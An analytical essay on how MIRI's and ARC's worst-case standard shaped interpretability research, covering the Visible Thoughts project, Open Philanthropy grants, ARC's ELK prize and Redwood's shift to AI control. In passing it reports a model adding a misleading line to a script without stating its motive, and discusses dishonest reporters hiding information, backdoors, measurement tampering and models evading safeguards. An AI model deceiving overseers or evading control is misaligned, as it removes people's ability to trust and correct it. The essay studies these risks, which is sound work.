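$-\log p(t \mid h)$ and $-\log p(y \mid h, t)$

The first is small when the model gives a high probability to the thought the author wrote, and the second is small when it gives a high probability to the passage.

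MIRI would then check whether an untrained reader could use the thoughts to predict where the story was going, and whether changing a thought changed the story in a controllable way. The second check matters because a model could write a sensible thought and then ignore it. Neither check would reveal reasoning that the model did without writing it down. MIRI called the project less ambitious than Circuits because it left open how the model would produce its thoughts internally.

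Soares, who wrote the announcement, had little hope for alignment plans that depend on AIs having thoughts people can read. He and Yudkowsky nevertheless wanted evidence about how far modern systems could be made to work that way. He added that their reason for choosing the project wasn't that they thought it better than Circuits. According to Soares, MIRI had said for years that work like Olah's "deserves all possible dollars that can be productively spent on it".

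This is the MIRI leaders' strongest endorsement of funding, though it covers only money that can be spent "productively". If Yudkowsky was right that money mostly buys poor work, that amount might be quite small.

MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten stories and $1 million for a further hundred. It expected each story to have about 1,000 steps and 300,000 words, and to take a skilled author two months. At that length, it would have paid $20 a step for the first ten stories and $10 a step for the rest. The full $1.2 million was a lot compared with MIRI's yearly spending, which by its own account ranged from $5.4 million to $7.7 million between 2019 and 2023.

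Soares and Yudkowsky also hoped the bounty would attract someone who could run projects without constant supervision, because they believed a lack of such people limited MIRI most.

In March 2023 MIRI withdrew the $20,000 prizes and began paying all new authors $10 a step. It stopped recruiting writers that October and closed the project in May 2024. MIRI had wanted a dataset and an organiser, but "neither hope played out", according to its *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024). Machine learning had also advanced, so a dataset that would have been useful in 2022 might no longer be. The newsletter mentions no results from training a model on the stories.

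The idea has lasted better than the project. Companies such as OpenAI now monitor the reasoning that their models write out, and they have run into a limitation that MIRI's checks did not address. For example, when Claude Mythos Preview added a misleading line to its script, it wrote nothing about its apparent motive.

Neither the announcement nor the newsletter mentions a grant to researchers doing Circuits-style work, so MIRI seems to have expressed support for them without funding them. This is only weak evidence that the support was insincere, because MIRI was a small non-profit with its own research to fund, and Olah was by then at Anthropic, which had far more money.

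### Soares and Bensinger in July 2022

Soares's July 2022 post, which set out three demanding conditions for interpretability to solve alignment, is mostly a complaint about the field. He thought most researchers weren't working on the problem he expected to kill everyone. Some studied features of current systems that had little to do with it, and others improved AI's capabilities to "stay near the action". He made an exception for interpretability, which he thought was "getting rightful efforts", and wrote, "I full-throatedly endorse humanity putting more effort into interpretability."

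He did criticise its aims. He thought researchers had chosen targets they could reach, and that they might reach all of them without understanding a mind well enough to reshape it. If some of them took on that harder task, he would count it as a real attempt at the central problem, even if he had little hope for their particular programme.

Rob Bensinger, a MIRI colleague who helped edit the post, gave interpretability even higher priority. He was replying on Twitter to Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher who wanted to teach AI systems how to extend their idea of good behaviour to unfamiliar situations. Bensinger agreed that somebody would have to solve this eventually, but thought "the big bottleneck is understandability / interpretability". Soares said he liked the response. Bensinger didn't explain the claim in his brief reply, but calling interpretability the bottleneck suggests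 that it deserves more effort.

### Why support research that will probably fail

It can make sense to fund a programme that will probably fail if the alternatives look worse, or if enough other programmes might succeed. Soares gave the second reason when he discussed Wentworth's work on natural abstractions. He didn't expect it to succeed, but he would start to think the odds were favourable if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred largely independent agendas that looked about as good to him.

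Suppose that each agenda has a 2% chance of solving the problem. The chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is

$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%$

With only five agendas, it is about 10%. So someone can expect every individual programme to fail and still want many more of them.

Supporting many programmes works only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Yudkowsky complained that dangerous AI would arrive before Olah's tools were ready, in which case a hundred slow programmes could fail as easily as one. Someone who thinks this is the main risk has much less reason to add programmes and more reason to look for ways to gain time.

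In April 2023, Soares ranked interpretability among the most useful kinds of research that many people can work on in small steps. He thought it still needed vision and genius, but that newcomers could contribute without first having a new idea about the foundations of intelligence. This partly addresses Yudkowsky's worry about money, because such a field can use more people than one that depends on a few exceptional thinkers.

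Soares supported interpretability despite his objections because he was comparing how much it and other research might improve the odds. None of this reasoning follows the worst-case standard, under which any one of his objections could have ruled interpretability out.

### Whether interpretability would speed up AI

Soares endorsed interpretability research in 2022, but he wrote that "some grim part of me" expected people to use it to make AI more capable long before it was good enough to help with the hardest alignment problems. This was his main reservation about supporting it.

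*The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023) counts Soares among a growing number of researchers who thought the field might do some harm. The post points out that models people don't understand are harder to improve as well as riskier to rely on. Engineers who can see how a network reaches its answers can also see where it wastes computation or makes mistakes.

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Soares still supported the research but didn't think researchers should keep publishing all of it indefinitely. He wanted them to keep private any insights that could significantly advance the most capable systems. He proposed a network of people from different organisations who would share their findings freely with one another and promise not to use them to build stronger AI.

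He didn't yet ask anyone to stop publishing. He guessed that the field wasn't close to any such discovery, and that it needed to grow, which secrecy would slow. He also thought it much more important to keep ordinary capabilities research private. But he expected that a field successful enough to matter would find serious improvements in capability before it made AI safe. He left the decision to the researchers and said he had no good solution.

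One commenter thought Soares was treating interpretability too much like a theory that a few people could complete in private, whereas software tools get better when thousands of people use them, complain and make small changes. The commenter would accept AI being six months further ahead after five years if it meant everyone could easily look inside their models. Another pointed out that if only worried researchers held back, the fastest progress would come from teams that weren't worried.

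There was little evidence either way. A third commenter knew of only two papers, both recent and from the same laboratory, in which interpretability had led to better language models. Most advances had come from trial and error, but that would become more expensive as models grew, and developers might then look to interpretability for ideas.

The two uses can be closely connected in practice. Anthropic later traced Claude's unexpected Russian answers to faulty training data with the same tool that had helped it recognise when a model suspected a test. Fixing a fault like that improves a product, but it is a much smaller advance than the kind of breakthrough Soares feared. He worries mainly because he expects the large gains in capability to come first, and one small repair can't test that expectation.

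### From research to a worldwide halt

MIRI's leaders had compared interpretability with other options, including slowing AI research. They initially doubted that option, though their view soon changed. In the 2021 chat, a participant asked about making the public afraid of AI research so that every project became harder. Yudkowsky guessed that this would cause a delay of between three months and two years, and asked, "What's that delay for, if we all die at the end?" He also feared that governments would respond by racing to build their own AGI. In July 2022, Soares said global regulation "can't be done", though he encouraged people to prove him wrong. He thought the world would need technical solutions anyway.

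MIRI later wrote in its newsletter that ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had made the public much more aware of AI. It also wrote that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. These staff members became more worried that developers could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no new ideas. In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium because he thought the six-month pause others had proposed was too short.

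MIRI scaled back its alignment research in 2021 and 2022 while it reconsidered its strategy. In early 2024, it announced that it would try to persuade policymakers and the public to shut down the development of frontier AI everywhere "before it is too late" (MIRI, 2025). It hired writers and set up a team to work on the technical side of governance. Yudkowsky and Soares made the same case to general readers in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

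The new strategy reflects MIRI's pessimism about solving alignment in time. MIRI could adopt it without thinking less of interpretability than Soares did in 2022 and 2023. A halt would give interpretability researchers more time, which Yudkowsky thought Olah lacked. A halt enforced by governments would also make it harder to use these researchers' discoveries to build a more powerful system.

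## Money and researchers, 2019–2022

MIRI's leaders wanted more money to go to interpretability, but MIRI didn't make grants. The largest funder of AI safety in these years was Open Philanthropy, which advised Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, on their giving. Its published grants are the best record of what outside donors gave to each kind of research, but they leave out what companies spent themselves. That gap matters more for interpretability than for theory, because Olah's team worked first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and AI companies don't publish their research teams' budgets.

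### Grants to MIRI and ARC

Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI grew quickly up to 2020. Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 in 2016, despite "strong reservations" about its research agenda, and then $3.75 million over three years from October 2017. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records another $2,652,500 over two years. The largest grant, $7,703,750 over two years, came in April 2020. MIRI (2020) added the roughly $1.06 million it was still due from the 2019 grant and worked out that Open Philanthropy would be paying it

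$\frac{7.70 + 1.06}{2} = 4.38$

million dollars a year, or about 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021.

These figures somewhat overstate the money for theory, because all of the grants were for general support and MIRI's plans for the 2019 money included workshops, internships and a summer programme as well as research. Open Philanthropy set the size of the 2020 grant by pooling the judgements of a committee, so the amount cannot be read as a verdict on MIRI's approach.

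A lack of money doesn't seem to have held MIRI back. It spent about $7.5 million in 2020 and a similar amount in 2021, while it was cutting back its research. By the end of 2021 it had about $30 million in cash and pledges, or roughly five years' spending, largely thanks to cryptocurrency donations. MIRI didn't run a fundraiser that winter. Open Philanthropy's records for 2022 list no new grant to MIRI, but given these reserves, that may not mean the funder had lost interest.

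ARC received much less. Open Philanthropy gave it $265,000 in March 2022 and a two-year grant of $1,250,000 that November. ARC had published the ELK report before either grant, and at the end of 2021 it was hiring but not asking for donations. Paying two or three people to think and write costs very little compared with training models, so a small budget is weak evidence that funders thought little of ARC's work.

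### The 2021 request for proposals

Open Philanthropy made its clearest move towards interpretability in October 2021, when it invited anyone, inside or outside universities, to apply for up to $1 million over up to two years for alignment projects that worked with deep learning systems. Asya Bergal, who ran the request for proposals with Nick Beckstead, posted it as *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (abergal, 2021). It listed four research directions: interpretability, measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, and making AI truthful and honest. The last overlaps with ELK, but a purely mathematical project like most of MIRI's would have been a poor fit.

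Olah wrote the part on interpretability, titled *Interpretability*, and asked for progress towards his familiar goal of reverse-engineering networks well enough to audit them. Christiano commented under Olah's text that he was "very excited about this kind of interpretability research". He particularly liked work on small parts of models in which researchers didn't worry too much about scaling, and thought it could provide compelling warnings about future risks. So Christiano, who founded ARC, did not insist that other people's interpretability projects meet his own worst-case standard before they got money.

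The awards came in April 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* originally gave a total of $14,459,002 and named six recipients for interpretability, including David Bau at Northeastern University and Roger Grosse at the University of Toronto. Open Philanthropy changed the total to $15,700,072 in March 2024, and the revised list has five names under interpretability out of 23. Neither version shows how much each recipient got. If all 23 received the same amount, the share for interpretability was

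$15.70 \times \frac{5}{23} \approx 3.4$

million dollars. The earlier list gives $3.6 million by the same method. Both are guesses, since one laboratory may have received several times as much as another, and the list may not name everybody. If none of the five received more than the $1 million that applicants could ask for, the most they could have received together is $5 million.

Two smaller grants followed, $562,128 to Bau's group in November 2022 for research on interpreting large language models and $50,000 to FAR.AI in December for interpretability. They bring the estimated total for the year to about $4 million, or about 6% of the roughly $72 million Open Philanthropy granted for AI risk. That estimate counts only projects Open Philanthropy had clearly labelled as interpretability.

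Open Philanthropy's AI grants rose from about $19 million in 2020 to $68.5 million in 2021, but $47 million of the 2021 money went to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy think tank in Washington. The total is therefore a poor guide to funding for research on worst-case guarantees or empirical interpretability.

### Redwood's $20 million

The biggest difficulty in comparing the two sides is how to classify Redwood Research. Open Philanthropy gave it four grants totalling $9,420,000 in 2021 and another $10,700,000 in August 2022 to cover 18 months. The total of $20.1 million is more than Open Philanthropy gave MIRI, ARC and the labelled interpretability projects combined between 2019 and 2022.

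Redwood worked on both worst-case guarantees and interpretability, first with its injury filter and then with causal scrubbing. The grants were for general support, and the grant pages don't divide the money between projects.

Which side received more money depends on how one classifies Redwood. Without Redwood, MIRI and ARC received about $11.9 million and interpretability about $4 million. If all of Redwood's money counts as interpretability, that side leads by $24.1 million to $11.9 million. If it all counts as work towards the worst-case standard, interpretability trails by $4 million to $32 million. The true split is somewhere between these, but it can't be determined from the records.

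The entries also change, so repeating this count from an older copy of the records would give slightly different answers. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Tuna and Moskovitz give, once listed Redwood's 2021 support as two grants totalling $8,790,000, rather than four totalling $9,420,000.

### How many people

Olah's team at OpenAI was small. *Curve Circuits*, published in January 2021, lists six authors, but this is only a rough guide to the team's size because an author list can include outsiders and omit team members.

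The best-known headcount for the whole field is Stephen McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022). McAleese listed the organisations involved, estimated how many people at each worked full time on safety, and arrived at about 300 technical researchers and 100 others. The technical total included 15 people at Anthropic, 12 at Redwood, 2 at ARC and 20 each at OpenAI and DeepMind.

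These numbers cover every kind of technical safety research, so they give only an upper limit on the number working on interpretability. Some of Anthropic's 15 worked with Olah, while others trained models to be helpful and harmless or worked on other safety problems. The figure for ARC may be slightly low, since its November 2022 paper on heuristic arguments has three authors. Of the 300, 50 are listed under the Alignment Forum, a website, to account for researchers who wouldn't appear on any organisation's staff page.

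Individual entries can be far off. After readers commented, McAleese cut the estimate for Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, from 10 people to 4. The count also misses people who divide their time between safety and other research, or who do relevant work without calling it safety. This probably affects the estimates for interpretability more than those for theory, because many academics study what neural networks learn without any interest in AI catastrophe, while few people did MIRI's kind of mathematics for reasons unrelated to it.

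By 2025 the estimate had risen to about 600 full-time technical researchers, double the figure from three years earlier, and 500 others. It doesn't show how many of the technical researchers worked on interpretability.

### The record by year

The table lists each grant under the year Open Philanthropy awarded it and excludes Redwood. "None identified" means that no grant for that purpose was found, though someone may still have paid for the work.

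| Year | Interpretability grants | MIRI and ARC grants | People counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | None identified | $2.65 million (MIRI) | No figure | Open Philanthropy |
| 2020 | None identified | $7.70 million (MIRI) | About 6 in OpenAI's interpretability work | Open Philanthropy; authors of *Curve Circuits* |
| 2021 | None identified; request opened in October | None identified | No figure | Open Philanthropy |
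| 2022 | About $4.0 million | $1.52 million (ARC) | At most 15 at Anthropic; 2 at ARC | Open Philanthropy; *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* |

The drop in funding for MIRI and ARC between 2020 and 2021 is an accounting effect, because MIRI's two-year grant is counted entirely in 2020. Spreading it evenly would put $3.85 million in each year. Recipients of the 2022 interpretability funding could also spend it over two years, and much of the resulting research would have appeared in 2023 or 2024.

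The table also leaves out smaller funders. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many individual researchers, granted about $1.5 million in 2020 and about $5 million in 2021. Roughly two-thirds of that went to AI, but there is no reliable breakdown of the AI grants by subject.

The FTX Future Fund, which relied on the fortune of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, promised large sums in 2022. FTX collapsed that November, and the fund never paid some of what it had promised. Including its announcements would therefore overstate how much funding AI safety received that year.

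### Papers and posts

The two sides' publications are also hard to count. In December 2020 Riedel and Deibel released a database of research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. They aimed for complete coverage only of conventionally formatted work from safety organisations between 2016 and 2020, which came to about 360 items. They included many items in other formats, but not all of them. This makes the two sides hard to compare, because the Circuits articles had an unusual format and much of MIRI's research was private. The first version also ends before Anthropic, ARC and Redwood had published anything.

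Annual reviews written for people choosing AI safety charities allow a rougher comparison, because they attach a subject label to each item they discuss:

| Label | 2020 review | 2021 review |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations (theory of the kind MIRI did) | 6 | 5 |
| Transparency or interpretability | 1 | 7 |

The turn towards interpretability within a year was much less dramatic than it looks. The 2020 review has no entry for *Zoom In*, and three of the seven interpretability items in 2021 came from MIRI and ARC themselves. These were MIRI's Visible Thoughts Project and two posts by Christiano on an early form of ELK. Without them, 2021 has five agent foundations items and four interpretability items.

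Because the two camps overlap, dividing the research between them works better for classifying arguments than for classifying researchers. Christiano's posts, for example, could reasonably be placed under either worst-case guarantees or empirical interpretability.

In a count of 2,328 conference papers on safety, adversarial robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. The count is useful evidence about academic machine learning, but it includes almost nothing from MIRI or ARC, which mostly published elsewhere, so it can't show whether interpretability grew relative to theory.

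### From 2020 to 2022

Interpretability research almost certainly grew over these two years, and the evidence for this doesn't depend on how budgets are divided. In 2020, the best-known interpretability work in AI safety came from one small team at OpenAI. By the end of 2022, Anthropic had its own team, Redwood was testing interpretations of language models, and Open Philanthropy was funding at least five academic projects.

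How much interpretability funding grew is far less certain. The estimate of $4 million in labelled grants could easily be off by $1–2 million, and the companies' spending, which may well have been larger, is unknown. Anthropic raised hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021 and 2022, but to build large models as well as study them, so counting that investment as interpretability funding would greatly overstate the total.

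In theory research, MIRI's spending stayed roughly level until it planned a modest cut for 2022, and ARC was a very small addition. Interpretability therefore probably grew relative to theory, even though theory received more in labelled grants over the four years. This is uncertain mainly because the comparison leaves out Redwood, which was bigger than either.

This evidence can't show much about whether the objections from MIRI and ARC changed where money went, because most of the funding decisions came too early. Open Philanthropy published its request two months before the ELK report and made the awards two months before *AGI Ruin*. Funders could have known both groups' general outlook by then, but not their full arguments. The growth at conferences from 2023 onwards came after those arguments were public, so the arguments evidently didn't stop researchers from entering the field, though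 it might have grown faster without them.

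## Case histories: whether the standard steered research choices

If the worst-case standard had moved researchers out of interpretability or kept them from entering it, some of them should have said so when they chose or dropped a topic. Counts of grants and papers don't show why researchers made these choices, but several groups have explained their decisions. Their explanations are imperfect evidence, because people make their reasons neater in hindsight, and those who never entered a field rarely write about why.

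### ARC's prize for ELK proposals

In early 2022 ARC offered $5,000 to $50,000 for proposals for training an honest reporter. *Prizes for ELK proposals* acknowledged that the hard cases might never come up in practice, but ARC wanted a strategy for which it could think of no counterexample. ARC also hoped that trying to solve the worst case would help people understand its research.

In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, urged people to enter the contest. He said it was mostly a way to find recruits for ARC, which then consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu. He liked the worst-case standard because researchers in alignment theory have no natural way to tell whether an insight matters, so they can easily spend years on "fake progress". At ARC, researchers could reject an idea after finding one conceivable failure, so they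 could get through many ideas quickly.

Karnofsky, who sat on ARC's board but was not on its staff, clearly gave the standard as a reason to spend time on a problem. But he also called experiments on AI systems one of the best ways to learn how hard alignment would be. Open Philanthropy funded experiments despite his enthusiasm for theory, and had invited proposals for interpretability research only a few months earlier.

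ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. Honourable mentions were worth $1,000 each, so the average prize was

$\frac{274{,}000 - 24{,}000}{32} \approx 7{,}800$

dollars. An earlier AI Alignment Prize had attracted 99 entries over four rounds between 2017 and 2019, according to figures on LessWrong. ARC was pleased with the quality of the entries, but most of them explored approaches it had already considered.

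The standard determined which ideas ARC paid for. For example, several people proposed rewarding the reporter if a second AI could use its answers to reconstruct the predictor's activations. A dishonest reporter could cheat by hiding information in its choice of words, so ARC gave only honourable mentions to proposals with this weakness. Other entrants restricted the wording and required the answers to be consistent with one another. To defeat these versions, ARC had to imagine a reporter that hid information in claims nobody could check, such as claims about the dark side of the moon. ARC considered this a further pessimistic assumption about the world, so it gave those entrants prizes.

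Another proposal was to train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, so that each reporter needed only a small change from the one before. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that starts to use a second, very different way of predicting the world. If the predictor gives this new method little weight at first, its output changes only slightly, but an honest reporter still has to learn a whole new translation, and simulating a human might be simpler. This is a problem for the plan Christiano described to Soares that July, in which ARC would update its reporter at every step of training.

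In the comments, Xu put the chance of a worst-case solution at about one in three. He didn't expect ARC to relax the problem until it found a fundamental reason the original couldn't be solved. One commenter called this a mistake that "locks out the most promising directions". Many different reporters fit the same training data, so the commenter thought a solution would have to use some structure in the model, which is impossible if it must work for every model. The standard was clearly steering ARC's research at this point, and the commenter was objecting that it steered ARC away from the kind of regularity that interpretability researchers look for.

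Not all the contest winners followed ARC into theory. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists Sam Marks as receiving the largest award, $20,000, and Jacob Hilton as receiving $10,000 for one proposal and sharing $5,000 for another. Hilton later worked at ARC on its backdoor theorems and on estimating rare failures. Marks went to Anthropic, where he led the auditing game in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. Both continued to study how to find out what a model isn't revealing, Hilton mainly through mathematics and Marks through experiments. They may well have done so without the prize, since people who enter such a contest are already interested in the subject.

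### Redwood's changes of direction

Redwood Research chose its first project with worst cases in mind. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that a single failure of a powerful AI could be catastrophic, and that adversarial training was a way to improve "worst-case performance". Redwood said success would have been the first demonstration that a deep learning system could avoid a hard-to-define catastrophe with extremely high reliability.

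Redwood added interpretability in late 2021, while it still thought the injury filter was going well. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt gave several reasons: Anthropic had shared its unpublished work on language models, the research looked promising, and Shlegeris thought it would suit his strengths in mathematics and inventing concepts. Redwood often consulted Christiano, the person most closely associated with the worst-case standard, who considered interpretability a reasonable idea and suggested some research directions.

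Ryan Greenblatt had joined that December and at first worked only on the theory of relaxed adversarial training. He and Shlegeris recalled hoping that within a few months ARC would make enough progress that they would feel they had a good solution to alignment. When Greenblatt's theoretical work made no progress, Redwood moved him to interpretability.

His main project there was to explain how small language models choose between "is" and "was" as the next word. He had picked this question because it mattered a lot to the models' performance, whereas he thought other researchers tended to pick behaviours that were easy to explain. He broke the model's preference into a sum:

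$\text{score} = \sum_i a(w_i) + \sum_{i<j} b(w_i, w_j) + \dots$

Here $a(w_i)$ is the effect of a single word and $b(w_i, w_j)$ is the extra effect of two words together, with further terms for larger groups. He read a huge number of examples and found many small rules, some of which corrected others, but no simple description that reproduced the model's choices. He concluded that researchers who discover a real mechanism can easily mistake it for the whole explanation when many smaller mechanisms also contribute.

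Redwood's results with causal scrubbing supported the same conclusion, because published explanations scored much lower than the team had expected. In December 2022, during a week's break in Redwood's interpretability boot camp, Shlegeris wondered whether the research was worth so much effort. He and his colleagues tried to list problems that could be solved only by understanding a model's internals, but they usually found that an easier method would work.

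Redwood therefore left interpretability because of its results, and because simpler methods looked better. Neither Shlegeris nor Greenblatt said they left because interpretability couldn't provide a guarantee. But they judged explanations by how much of a model's behaviour each one covered, a demanding test. Someone who only wanted tools that catch some problems some of the time might have stayed. Shlegeris admitted that Redwood had "more negativity in our hearts" than Anthropic's interpretability researchers or Nanda, and that it was less inclined to look for a different goal that its tools could reach.

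In September 2022, after taking up interpretability, Redwood still called adversarial training one of the most promising approaches and was planning further experiments on simpler tasks. It continued its interpretability work in the first half of 2023 by looking for problems on which access to a model's internals should give researchers an advantage. One was detecting backdoors while a model runs, but simple methods beat the more sophisticated ones inspired by causal scrubbing. Another was detecting when an AI has tampered with measurements, a testable form of the SmartVault's camera problem.

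Redwood then turned to AI control, which develops safeguards meant to work even if a model is trying to get around them. This is a pessimistic assumption about the model's intentions, but the work began with the practical question of what would most reduce the chance of a takeover if a company was going to build powerful AI soon and would make only limited sacrifices for safety. A safeguard can be a good answer even if someone can imagine it failing.

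Shlegeris and Greenblatt were looking back several years later, after they had decided that Redwood should probably not have worked on interpretability at all. Their recollections could therefore make their doubts sound more orderly than they were at the time. Greenblatt also wondered whether Redwood had since become too reluctant to attempt ambitious research.

### MIRI's closed programme

MIRI's decision to look for a replacement for gradient descent is stronger evidence that the standard influenced the choice of research topics. Its leaders chose the programme partly because they thought systems like those of the time would be too opaque to align. Alongside the theoretical work, MIRI hired engineers to build software for testing its ideas, much of it in Haskell. The aim was what MIRI called deconfusion, which means understanding a subject such as optimisation well enough to stop accidentally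 talking nonsense about it. MIRI warned that its new algorithms would not be able to classify images any time soon.

In 2018 nobody involved expected the research to end soon. Two years later MIRI gave up on it, citing slow progress as one reason, since its leaders expected AGI to arrive before work at that pace could help. Some staff left, some tried to rescue parts of the programme, and others tried something new. The leaders still had some hope for the underlying theory, so they didn't stop because of a single decisive counterexample.

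They also said their next projects probably wouldn't resemble those popular outside MIRI. When MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research in 2023, it again cited a lack of time, saying that alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction.

Some former MIRI staff moved towards experiments. Shlegeris had worked on MIRI's closed programme before he helped start Redwood, and Hubinger went on to study sleeper agents at Anthropic. MIRI's concerns could plausibly have reached experimental research through them, even though its programme produced little that outsiders could use.

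### Other reasons the field was small

Olah kept working on interpretability after he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Starting again at a new company, on language models instead of vision networks, probably delayed some publications, but the worst-case standard seems unlikely to be the cause.

The field also lost its most distinctive journal in July 2021, when *Distill*'s volunteer editors put it on hiatus, citing burnout and growing doubts about whether authors needed a journal when they could publish interactive articles themselves. *Distill* had given the Circuits work peer review and a form of publication that academics recognised. Anthropic's team published on its own website instead, so the hiatus probably mattered more to researchers who needed journal articles for their careers.

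A shortage of people with the right skills and support seems to have been a more important cause. Shlegeris recalled that AI safety in 2021 consisted largely of MIRI and scattered academics and students. Students who were very worried about an AI takeover usually had supervisors who weren't. Redwood and Anthropic were competing for some of the same recruits.

In December 2021 Redwood ran a three-week machine learning boot camp in Berkeley for about 40 people, mainly to help people already interested in AI safety get jobs and do them better. Its boot camp a year later was specifically about interpretability. ARC and MIRI had published their main arguments in between, which evidently didn't stop Redwood from offering the topic or participants from signing up. But two courses by one organisation can't represent training programmes in general, and Redwood naturally taught what it was working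 on.

Limited access to large models explains only part of the early shortage. Anyone could download InceptionV1, the vision network that Olah's team studied, so outsiders could have joined the Circuits work without a company's help. Access mattered more once researchers turned to language models. Greenblatt's models had only two to four layers, and Redwood's later research on measurement tampering was harder because the models it used had limited abilities.

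### The complaint that too many people joined

By 2023 some critics thought interpretability was attracting too much effort. That August, in the essay "Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability", Charbel-Raphaël Segerie reviewed the ways the field was supposed to reduce risk and found most unconvincing. Segerie also thought too many junior researchers were choosing interpretability over other technical work. Earlier that year, Stephen Casper, who led the tests with trojans in an image classifier, had published a critical series, the "Engineer's Interpretability Sequence".

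These complaints were based on a different standard from ARC's, under which a tool is objectionable if it might fail in some plausible case. Segerie asked whether the tools would be worth the effort compared with other research, which is closer to Redwood's reason for leaving. If he was right about the number of newcomers, the worst-case arguments had done little to discourage them.

Soares had given almost the opposite advice that April, when he recommended interpretability as a field in which many people could make small contributions. The two views are partly compatible, because a field that is easy to join can be useful and still take too many people from other work. Whether interpretability had done so depends on what the newcomers would have worked on instead, which a count of researchers cannot show.

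The dispute continued after both sides had more results. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the stronger claim that years of effort had failed to provide insight into AI behaviour. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year was a clear counterexample. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* recommends judging the sceptics' claims one at a time instead of dismissing the whole field. It notes that language generation was once a niche topic and that reinforcement learning was deeply unfashionable until about 2022. These examples are a good reason to keep some people working on interpretability, but they don't establish how many are needed.

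### Influence on topics and on questions

The worst-case standard did determine some research topics. ARC organised its research around it, and Redwood chose to work on the injury filter partly because of it. MIRI's closed programme is a less certain case, because its leaders predicted that ordinary systems would be too opaque in practice, not just that they might be in the worst case. All three organisations were small and already had close ties to the people making these arguments.

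Outside this circle, the documented decisions give little evidence that the worst-case standard led anyone away from interpretability. Google DeepMind's team also changed course for practical reasons, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises choosing problems that suit a team's strengths. If the standard had been the main influence, the team would have had a reason to leave interpretability altogether, because its new approach offers no guarantee either.

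There is better evidence that ARC influenced which questions experimenters asked. Burns et al. and Mallen et al. both designed experiments around ARC's ELK problem, but did not adopt ARC's requirement that a solution work in every case. ARC's influence on deception research is harder to isolate, because Olah was already using auditing games in 2019, before ARC existed.

The standard may also have discouraged people without leaving a record. A student who read *AGI Ruin* in 2022 and decided against interpretability would not appear in any of these cases. But it would have taken many such students to have a large effect on the field's size, and the field was growing at the time.
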